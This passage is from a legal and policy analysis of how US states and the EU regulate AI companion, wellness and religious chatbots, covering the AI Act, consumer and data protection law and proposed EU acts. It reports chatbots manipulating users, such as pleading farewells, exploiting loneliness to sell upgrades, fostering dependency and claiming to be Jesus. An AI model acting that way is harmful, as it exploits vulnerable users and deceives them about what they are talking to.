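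This difference has political and legal causes. Teenagers' deaths prompted much of the legislation, and bereaved parents campaigned for it. Courts also give states more room to protect minors, while adults can reasonably object to a government deciding whether they may have a flattering companion. Most research on attachment, however, has studied adults, who have less legal protection than minors. The research on manipulative farewells, the four-week ChatGPT trial and the year-long Character.AI survey all involved adult participants.

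### Illinois bans AI therapy and Utah sets conditions

An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals can use AI for administrative work and, with the client's written consent, for tasks such as keeping session records, but the AI must not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling by clergy and other religious leaders, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

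Utah allows mental health chatbots under conditions that have applied since May 2025. The company must disclose that the product is AI before the user can start, again after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. With limited exceptions, it cannot sell or share users' health information or messages, and it cannot use the messages to choose advertisements. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation. A company gains a legal defence against some claims if it files and follows a written policy on matters such as testing and the role of licensed therapists.

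In Illinois, a student with anxiety cannot legally buy AI therapy, but a company may sell her a similar chatbot for "self care", and the therapy law doesn't protect the privacy of her conversations with it. In Utah, she can use a mental health chatbot, and the company cannot sell what she tells it. Utah's definition of a mental health chatbot also depends partly on whether a reasonable person would believe that it can treat or help manage a mental health condition, so a company is less likely to escape its duties by changing its marketing.

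Illinois offers stronger protection than Utah against a company that openly replaces therapists with untested software. But Earkick's relabelling shows how easily a maker can avoid a rule that depends on how it describes its product, and Ash's maker had reason to complain that less specialised chatbots stayed available in the state. Utah's rules seem better suited to the products people use, if the state enforces them. Utah also negotiates with companies. According to Cooley, its agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, gives the company regulatory flexibility in return for operating on agreed terms.

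Other states restrict the use of professional titles. Delaware bars any "nonhuman entity" from using designations such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". This would stop a chatbot from posing as a psychiatrist but not from offering companionship.

### The free speech objections

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's 2026 law is too vague and raises First Amendment concerns. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier draft on constitutional grounds. That draft would also have let individuals sue, whereas the final version leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

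The objection is strongest against the bans on flattery and personal opinions, because they restrict replies based on their content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, so protecting minors does not justify every restriction. New York can answer that it is regulating the design of a product and that software has no opinions to express. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. Limits on notifications and session length, which California chose, should be easier to defend. If a court strikes down some of New York's categories, a clause in the law is meant to preserve the others.

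Required notices also raise a compelled speech question. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued New York over mental health warnings on social media. The group complains that the state is forcing websites to deliver the state's message (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A notice that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend because it states a fact about the product, whereas companies can dispute whether social media damages mental health.

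### Compliance costs and federal attempts to override the states

A companion app with teenage users in both California and New York must meet two different standards. In California it can cite a risk assessment and reasonable precautions. New York's law covers what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, so Brinsa warns that generally good behaviour may not excuse a single bad reply. Large companies can pay for separate settings in each state, but a developer with five employees may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rules everywhere or to refuse minors. Refusing minors would also deprive teenagers of the better products.

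These costs are the most reasonable argument for a single federal law. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 called for one with minimal burdens and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Cooley notes that the order does not itself cancel any state law. The order also told officials not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety. That exception would protect much of the companion legislation but leave rules for adults more likely to be overridden.

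Congress has since considered several proposals to override state AI laws. A House draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Companion laws mostly govern how a finished product treats its users, so they might have remained in force. The White House then offered to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine overriding state laws with a federal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

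None of these proposals appears to have become law, so companies still have to follow the state rules. Overriding those rules without replacing them would remove crisis protocols in twelve states, but replacing them with a federal duty of care that covered adults could protect more people than the state rules do now.

### Do reminders that the chatbot is AI help?

No published trial seems to have tested the repeated reminders that New York requires. The closest evidence comes from experiments with AI labels. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

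A label can therefore weaken the feeling that draws people to a chatbot. This might reduce attachment, but also the relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues traced mainly to feeling heard. The experiment tested single messages, so it did not measure how a reminder affects someone who has known for a year that her companion is software.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that such reminders could distress isolated people. Someone who turned to a chatbot because nobody else would listen may find it painful to be told repeatedly that it is not human. They also doubt that reminders prevent attachment, since many users become attached while knowing that the companion is AI. Their concern is plausible for a user in crisis, but it rests on related research rather than on a test of the reminders themselves.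 It also does not count against a clear notice at the start or an honest answer when someone asks, both of which protect people who are confused about whether they are talking to a human.

Reminders every three hours are unlikely to have large effects, good or bad, on most people. Even the heaviest user in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged under half an hour a day, so few participants would ever have seen one. The reminders would mainly reach people in very long sessions, including some who are becoming manic or delusional. Suggesting that these people stop and sleep may help them more than reminding them that they are talking to software.

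Shi and colleagues propose notices based on the content of the conversation instead of its length. A chatbot would tell the user when a practical task had turned into emotional support, and would occasionally suggest sharing the problem with a friend, relative or professional. These prompts are untested too, and software would sometimes misjudge when to show them. But they would reach someone who asked for help with an email and ended up talking about his anger long before three hours had passed.

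## What the EU AI Act requires of these products

The European Union's AI Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and this is its main requirement for most companions and wellness apps. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies outside the EU that offer apps to people there, even for free. A company that builds a companion on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name counts as that companion's "provider", so it cannot leave compliance to OpenAI.

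The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few practices, imposes extensive duties for "high-risk" systems and requires transparency for systems that might mislead people. It adds no duties for software such as spam filters. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties but left the start date for chatbot notices unchanged.

| Level | Products it could cover here | Start date | Maximum fine |
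|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Chatbots that manipulate users or exploit certain vulnerabilities, with significant harm | February 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2025) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High-risk, listed uses | Apps that infer emotion from a voice or face | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk, regulated products | Medical devices that need outside assessment | August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
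| Transparency | Nearly all chatbots | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A small app company with €9 million in annual turnover could therefore pay at most €630,000 for a prohibited practice and €270,000 for a missing AI notice.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. An authority has to establish four elements and a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm:

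1. A company has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to the user or others, or is reasonably likely to.

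Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must again show that the system was marketed or used, that it materially distorted behaviour, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. It does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, apply these bans to several chatbots. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The manipulation ban applies if the company failed to take appropriate precautions, even if it never intended the harm. In another, a companion app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. A therapeutic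 chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products could violate the ban on exploiting vulnerability.

The Act's ban on manipulation can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate users. A model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they receive high ratings during training. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

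The guidelines are not binding, and lawyers read them differently. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm note, the Commission wants a broad interpretation of the bans. But the guidelines also state that, because the bans carry the highest fines, "their scope should be interpreted narrowly". Authorities therefore have reason to be cautious in borderline cases.

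### A companion that uses loneliness to sell upgrades

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that nobody has called her all week. It replies that it longs to spend the evening with her, but can stay only if she upgrades to a €20-a-month plan.

The app is on the market, so the first element is easy to prove. The sales technique probably qualifies as manipulative, because the company timed the offer to exploit a psychological weakness. The European Commission gives a similar example of a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements. The woman may recognise the sales pitch, but the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

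The company would reply that this is ordinary advertising, which the Act does not treat as manipulative in itself. That defence would be much weaker if the software made the offer when it detected signs of distress than if it showed every user the same offer at the same time.

The authority would then have to show that the technique was likely to make people buy upgrades they would otherwise have refused. The company's own experiments could be the best evidence, for example if they showed that twice as many people upgraded when the character mentioned their loneliness.

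The case would probably fail on harm, because €20 a month is not a significant loss for most people. It would be different if the authority found users who had gone into debt to keep their companions or had stopped seeing friends because of them.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability would not cover most customers. The Commission excludes loneliness from it because anyone can be lonely, but says the manipulation ban may cover exploiting loneliness. The vulnerability ban could apply if the company targeted lonely pensioners or teenagers, because of their age. The threshold for significant harm is also lower for such groups, especially children.

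### Why significant harm is hard to show

The Act does not define "significant harm". Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not qualify, while serious injury or suicide clearly does.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced by the European consumer group BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that the requirement often excludes psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines do expressly include such harm, even when it builds up slowly. But their example of a companion app mentions suicidal behaviour as well as dependence, so it is unclear whether dependence alone would be enough.

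A bigger difficulty is proving that a particular design caused the harm. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells count as "subliminal" techniques under the Act. "Purposefully manipulative" seems to fit better, since users can read the messages. Either way, keeping someone in a chat for another minute is not significant harm, and the studies of long-term use could not establish that chatbots made users lonelier.

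Under the guidelines, a company is also not responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's life that make her depressed. Companies will often be able to use this defence, because many people turn to AI companions when they are already lonely or ill. The defence would be less convincing if the company's own software had flagged the user as suicidal.

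*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on generative AI and regulation, argues that the high harm threshold leaves much manipulation by language models outside the ban. This criticism is sound, but the paper describes the ban too narrowly, as limited to intentional and subliminal manipulation. Article 5 also covers deceptive techniques and unintended effects.

The ban may therefore do more to encourage precautions than to produce fines. The Commission advises companies to explain their systems' limits, give users control and follow industry standards for reducing harm. A company that had tested its chatbot with simulated vulnerable users and fixed the failures would be much harder to accuse of breaking the ban than one that had not tested its chatbot.

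### Which products are high-risk

Most text-based coaches, companions and spiritual guides are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, but not companionship or general wellness.

A chatbot is high-risk if it is a medical device in class IIa or above, the classes that an outside body must assess. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that the company must then manage risks and bias, keep technical documentation and logs, meet accuracy and cybersecurity standards, and provide for human oversight. The assessors can combine the checks under the AI Act with those under medical device law.

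Few chatbots are likely to take this route soon. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had European approval, although 59% posed as medical experts.

A wellness app or companion can also become high-risk by reading emotions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression. Software that infers sadness from the tremor in a user's voice meets this definition, but a chatbot that infers it from the typed message "I've been crying all day" does not, because typed words are not biometric data. The way a person types might count as biometric data, however, because the Act's definition of that term includes behavioural characteristics.

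Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm note, gives the example of a wearable that infers mood. A wearable that estimates only fatigue would probably not count as an emotion recognition system, since the Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state.

Voice chatbots are harder to classify. Some turn speech into text and respond only to the words. Others process the sound directly and may answer a shaky voice more gently, even without a separate mood detector. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system depends on the system's purpose, so the company could argue that its product is not meant to infer emotion. That argument would be hard to sustain if the company advertised a companion that "hears how you feel".

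The biometric test does not measure how much information a product has about its users or how badly its replies could hurt them. A companion can fall outside the high-risk category even if a user types out a detailed suicide plan to it, while a watch that guesses whether its wearer is cheerful is high-risk. There is some justification for the difference, since people choose what to type but cannot easily control what their voices reveal.

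Since August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition in a consumer app have had to tell people that it is operating. The high-risk duties for emotion recognition start only in December 2027. Products already on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, so companies that often replace their models may not keep the exemption for long.

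The Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that gave staff a wellness coach that detects stress in their voices could break this ban, even though people could legally use the same coach at home.

### Should companions be on the high-risk list?

BEUC wants stricter duties for the more immersive companions. The researchers tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency, and that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. My AI limited some features for young users but still raised concerns.

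The best argument for listing companions as high-risk is that high-risk duties apply before anyone is hurt. A company would have to treat dependence as a foreseeable risk, test for it and keep records. If it didn't, an authority could penalise it without having to prove that the chatbot had caused a particular user's breakdown.

One objection is that the category would be hard to define, because a rule for products sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, and a rule for any chatbot that can offer comfort would cover almost every general-purpose assistant. The paperwork would also burden small developers most, and delays in writing technical standards have left companies without detailed instructions.

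Adding companions to the Act's list of high-risk uses would not automatically lead to outside inspection, because companies check their own compliance for most listed uses. The change would probably also need new legislation, since the Commission can add uses by itself only within the areas the Act already lists, and none of these fits companionship.

A definition based on design features would answer part of the objection about scope. Legislators could cover products that combine a lasting persona, memory of the user and sales offers made within the relationship. An authority can check for those features without deciding whether a product counts as a companion.

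### The duty to disclose AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published that July, expressly include AI companions.

Companies must tell users clearly that they are interacting with an AI, no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Companies must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images and sound. Older products had until December 2, 2026 to add them, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). These marks cannot replace the notice, because users do not see them.

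For most chatbots, one prominent notice is likely to be enough. The European Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary where people may become attached or dependent, such as with AI companions, and in long conversations where users may be distressed or at risk of addiction-like behaviour. Its guidelines set no interval, unlike New York's three-hour rule, so a company could give reminders when users show signs of distress or confusion. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks what it is.

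Companies do not need a notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A computer-controlled character in a single-player game can qualify, as can a coding assistant available only to professional developers. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A company cannot rely on the exception if its product is available to children, older people or others who may find the use of AI less obvious, so nearly every companion, wellness and religious app falls outside it.

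### When the character says it is Jesus

Four of the five chatbots in Verhoef's study said they were Jesus when asked who they were. The law waives the notice that users are talking to AI only if that is already obvious. The chatbots' makers might argue that no reasonable adult believes Jesus is answering, but someone who knows he isn't might still think a pastor or volunteer is. ChatwithGod's users often ask whether they are talking to God, which also suggests that this is not obvious to everyone. Text With Jesus is rated 4+, so its maker would have particular trouble claiming that children are not part of its audience.

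The app therefore needs a notice at the start of the conversation, in words a child can understand. A disclaimer at the bottom of a web page would not be enough. The character can still speak as Jesus, but if a user asks "Are you really Jesus?", it could answer "I'm an AI character based on the Gospels." Replying "I am Jesus Christ" would conflict with the guidelines. Catloaf's chief executive has praised GPT-5 for staying in character, but a model that never breaks character creates a legal problem in Europe.

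An AI Jesus that appears on video may also need a label under the Act's rules on deep fakes, which apply to realistic images, audio and video but not to ordinary chat text. The definition covers content that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission extends "existing" to people who "could have plausibly existed", so a lifelike human Jesus probably counts as resembling an existing person. Whether the video would falsely appear authentic depends on its likely audience, including children and people with little experience of AI.

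Just Like Me would be wise to label its video calls with Jesus, though a cartoon Jesus would be much less likely to need the label. The Act allows a less intrusive label for evidently fictional works, but a company would struggle to argue that a paid session of spiritual guidance is fiction.

A company can violate the manipulation ban even if it tells users they are talking to an AI. For example, an app could state clearly that its Jesus character is software and still have the character tell a grieving woman that her faith requires another paid call. To enforce the ban, an authority would have to prove significant harm, as it would for the companion that exploits loneliness.

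### Who enforces the Act

Each member state chooses its own market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while national authorities supervise an app that a small company has built on OpenAI's model.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the enforcement of the bans "highly fragmented and decentralized". William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that in Ireland, several sectoral regulators share supervision of the transparency rules, and a new AI Office of Ireland is to coordinate them. If a suspected violation of the bans affects several countries, the national authority has to inform the other countries and the Commission, which can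 decide whether the practice is prohibited.

Anyone affected by a suspected breach can complain to an authority. Paul, Weiss adds that people can ask a national court to stop a prohibited practice, but the Act gives them no express right to damages, so a family seeking compensation would have to rely on other laws.

No authority appears to have fined a companion, wellness or religious chatbot under the AI Act yet. The notice duty took effect only four months ago, but fines for prohibited practices have been possible since August 2025. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 under Europe's older privacy law, without having to prove manipulation or significant harm.

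## European consumer and data protection law

European consumer and data protection law can be easier to use against companion and wellness apps than the AI Act, because neither requires an authority to prove significant harm. Under consumer law, it is usually enough to show that a sales practice is likely to change what people decide. Data protection law requires the company to show that it had a valid legal reason to use someone's personal information.

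### Misleading claims and aggressive selling

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net" that applies before, during and after a purchase. The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, and any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. An annex lists practices that are always unfair.

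An app advertised as "proven to reduce anxiety" would face much the same test in Europe as at the FTC, and courts and authorities can treat the claim as false if the company has no evidence for it. A false claim that an app "cures depression" is easier to challenge, because the annex to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims to cure an illness whether or not anyone shows that they influenced buyers.

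A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs people's freedom of choice. Authorities look at the timing and persistence of the pressure, at obstacles to cancelling, and at whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement. An AI Jesus that offers a paid call just after a woman types that her husband has died could meet this test. The company might have a weak defence in saying that no employee knew about the death, because its software stored the fact and used it to write the offer, but no court seems to have ruled on the point.

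The annex also forbids telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. A companion that says it will be deleted unless the user subscribes makes a similar appeal, but a fictional character has no job, so an authority would probably have to apply the general tests instead.

The directive gives some protection to vulnerable people. If a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect a group vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities judge the practice from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. People with depression fit this definition, but people who are lonely after a divorce fit it less well because their difficulty comes from their circumstances.

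### Why enforcement has been uneven

Each of the 27 member states wrote the directive into its own law, which its own authorities and courts enforce. They can easily disagree about what standards such as "professional diligence" require. *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*, a note by the law firm RPC, reports that the Commission's review of consumer law found inconsistent enforcement between countries. The review estimated the financial harm to consumers at €7.9 billion a year at least. That figure covers online commerce in general, so it is little help in estimating the harm from companion apps.

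Broad standards also make each case slow. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, argues that dark patterns spread even though they were often already illegal, because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. For example, the companies that marketed the horoscope service Nebula were in Cyprus, an EU country, yet the most detailed public case against them came from the FTC.

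### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. The EU's Digital Services Act took nearly two years to go from proposal to law, and at that pace the new rules would apply from late 2029.

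The Digital Fairness Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. Article 10 would forbid companies to design or run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms, which are services that publish what their users post. Character.AI may be one because its users publish characters. Replika probably is not, because it mainly generates private replies, so the new ban would close a gap in the existing law.

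The proposal would list ten dark patterns as unfair in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* gives the ten from a leaked draft, and Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that several are in the published version. The table offers an interpretation of how the proposal would apply to features of the apps described earlier. Its row on cancellation relies on the leaked draft.

| Feature | Under the 2005 directive | Under the proposed Act |
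|---|---|---|
| Cancelling is much harder than signing up | Unfair if the obstacles are onerous | Always unfair |
| A notification falsely suggests that a person has written | Unfair if it is likely to affect a decision | Always unfair |
| A character keeps urging a subscriber to reverse a cancellation | Unfair if the pressure significantly impairs choice | Probably always unfair |
| Prices appear only in in-app currency | Unfair if it hides the price and is likely to affect a decision | Company must show the value in real money |

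According to Punto Informatico, the draft also required a clear cancel button and banned automatic charges at the end of a free trial. That ban would have ruled out Nebula's "$5" reading if a court treated the paid first week as a trial. The published proposal would also forbid loot boxes for minors, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Loot boxes are paid game items with random contents, so this ban could affect companion apps that include games of chance.

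### What the proposal says about chatbots

Press reports differ on how far the Act would restrict AI companions. Punto Informatico announced "bans" for AI chatbots in its headline. According to *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026), the draft Bloomberg saw was milder and would have let adults switch off features that encourage them to spend too much time on a service, including AI that simulates a personal relationship to keep them talking.

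The published proposal takes the same approach. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that Article 17 treats "certain AI interactions", along with autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. In most cases, companies would have to let users turn these features off. The Act would therefore not ban companions, affectionate language or personas.

The ban on manipulative interfaces could do more than the off switch to limit emotional pressure. Manipulative farewells are unlikely to cause enough harm to break US unfairness law or the AI Act's ban on manipulation. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". An authority could therefore argue that a plea not to leave distorts such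 a decision, even if the user buys nothing. The Commission already takes this view in guidance on the 2005 directive, but that guidance does not bind courts.

The company could reply that an interface consists of buttons and menus, and that a character's words are content. That argument fits a chatbot poorly, because people operate it through conversation. It is stronger when the user wrote the possessive character herself.

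Vulnerability could also depend on circumstances. The proposal replaces infirmity, age or credulity with disability, age, credulity or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and these apps illustrate her concern. A recent bereavement would probably be grave enough, but a woman who has had nobody to talk to for months might have to prove that loneliness impaired her judgement.

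### Advertising based on confessions

OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertising on ChatGPT, which more than 100 million Europeans use. In a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Goutbeek (2026) argues that advertising gives AI companies the same incentives that degraded social media, and that the risks are harder to detect.

Article 12 of the proposal would partly address this by barring companies from targeting advertisements using profiles built on specially protected data, such as health or religion, or profiles of people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. An assistant could not use a conversation about depression to choose an advertisement for sleeping pills. The article would not clearly cover loneliness, which is not in itself an illness. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising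 that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves it out.

### Fines of up to 6%

*EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) explains that the largest fines depend on a reform of cross-border enforcement that the European Commission proposed alongside the Act. Under the reform, the Commission could investigate infringements that affect much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities coordinate a case, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

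If an app company had €50 million in worldwide turnover, including €10 million in the countries where it broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to €3 million, while a 4% national maximum would be €400,000. Under current rules, an infringement has an EU dimension only if it affects at least two-thirds of member states with two-thirds of the population. If that threshold stays, national authorities would still handle cases involving an app sold mainly to German Catholics.

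The Commission estimates that the Act would prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers a year, including lost time, while recurring costs to business would be €678 million, according to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*. The estimate of harm depends heavily on how the Commission values an hour of someone's time, which is especially hard when the person spent it with a companion they like.

### Is an off switch enough?

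EDRi thinks the proposal leaves too much to users. Before the proposal was published, EDRi argued in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that features that encourage people to spend time or money should be off by default, and that the law should presume addictive design unfair if it uses emotional profiling. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She expects users to find the off switches as tiresome as cookie banners.

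She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because the figure leaves out everyone who opposed action and consultations attract people with strong views.

Domínguez de Olazábal's criticism is nevertheless persuasive for companions, because the users most attached to a character are the least likely to switch off the features that keep them attached. Disabling the whole relationship by default would make little sense, since an adult who downloads Replika has chosen a relationship. But a company could turn off unprompted messages, streaks and pleas to stay by default without removing the companion. She also warns that companies might cite the off switch as a defence to a charge of manipulation, and wants the text to rule this out.

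BEUC, the European consumer group, had also called for an update to the law. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* argues that current law does not deal adequately with unfair practices online. BEUC's later tests of Replika and other AI companions support that view.

Academic lawyers have focused on the legal concepts. Before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, recommended widening "commercial practices" to cover every design and interaction that influences people online, and treating the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a breach of professional diligence. Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's proposed power to add dark patterns to the list without a new law, but want it to cover the list's other unfair practices too. Such a power would be useful for chatbots because a single update can change how they behave. EU Internet Law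 & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether new outright bans should be left to the Commission.

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission during its consultation that existing law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument is reasonable for misleading claims and hidden renewals, but less convincing for a companion's emotional pressure, which authorities can challenge only under broad standards that they have rarely applied to chatbots.

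### What the KIDS Act says about companions

The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission put forward on September 17, 2026, addresses AI relationships more directly. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 14 would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Their makers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). They would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games would not be allowed to switch such chatbots on automatically or display them prominently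 to minors. The rules would probably cover Text With Jesus, which has a 4+ age rating, and a version of ChatGPT that admits teenagers.

Roeingh doubts that companies can tell where attachment becomes dependency. An AI companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her and invite her back, and none of these messages would look harmful alone. A 10-year-old may also react differently from a 17-year-old. Current research has not established a threshold that companies could design for, and the software that Nguyen and colleagues tested did not detect compulsive use.

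Micro and small enterprises would not have to monitor risks after release. This is a serious weakness because many specialised companion apps come from small companies, and dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so a test before release is likely to miss it.

By default, chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. New York's law also restricts memory, but the European exception should let a chatbot remember a peanut allergy or a suicidal remark from the night before. Using the exception requires the company to keep some of the child's most sensitive disclosures, which creates a privacy risk.

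### Why prayers and moods need stronger protection

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Often a contract with the user is enough. Data about health, religious belief or sex life are "special categories", which a company may not use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a commercial app, the usable exception is nearly always explicit consent.

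| What the app stores | Kind of data | What the company usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Email address and payments | Ordinary | A contract with the user |
| "I had two panic attacks this week" | User's health | User's explicit consent |
| "Help me pray before Mass" | User's religion | User's explicit consent |
| "My brother has cancer" | Someone else's health | In principle, the brother's explicit consent |

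Companion apps have no easy way to handle personal data about the people their users mention. Users talk about their families, and a chatbot with a memory stores what they say. The GDPR exempts people's own private activities, so a user who mentions her brother doesn't breach it. The exemption doesn't cover the company, which cannot realistically ask the brother for permission.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be specially protected even if they reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. An account with a Catholic prayer app may therefore count as religious data even if the user never types anything. Providers of general-purpose assistants are in a harder position than providers of prayer apps, because they cannot know in advance which users will mention their religion or medication.

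Consent must be informed and specific to each purpose, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Ticking a box to accept the terms is not enough. The privacy policies of Linky and Nomi allow the use of personal data for "any purpose", which is very hard to reconcile with these rules. A company that wants to train a model on users' prayers needs a valid legal basis for the training as well as for processing the prayers to generate replies.

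A separate exception lets religious non-profits process data about members and people in regular contact with them, as long as they have safeguards and don't disclose the data outside the organisation without consent. A parish might rely on this for a small chatbot it runs itself, but Catloaf Software could not, because it is a commercial company.

The GDPR allows companies to use health data without consent to save a life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A suicidal user who can still send messages may not meet this condition, so a company that wants to warn a relative takes less legal risk if the user agreed beforehand, as in OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature.

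### The Italian case against Replika

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, which in effect blocked the app in the country. The authority was worried that the app, which promised to improve users' mood, gave children unsuitable replies. Luka said it excluded minors, but people could sign up with little more than a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block those who said they were under age.

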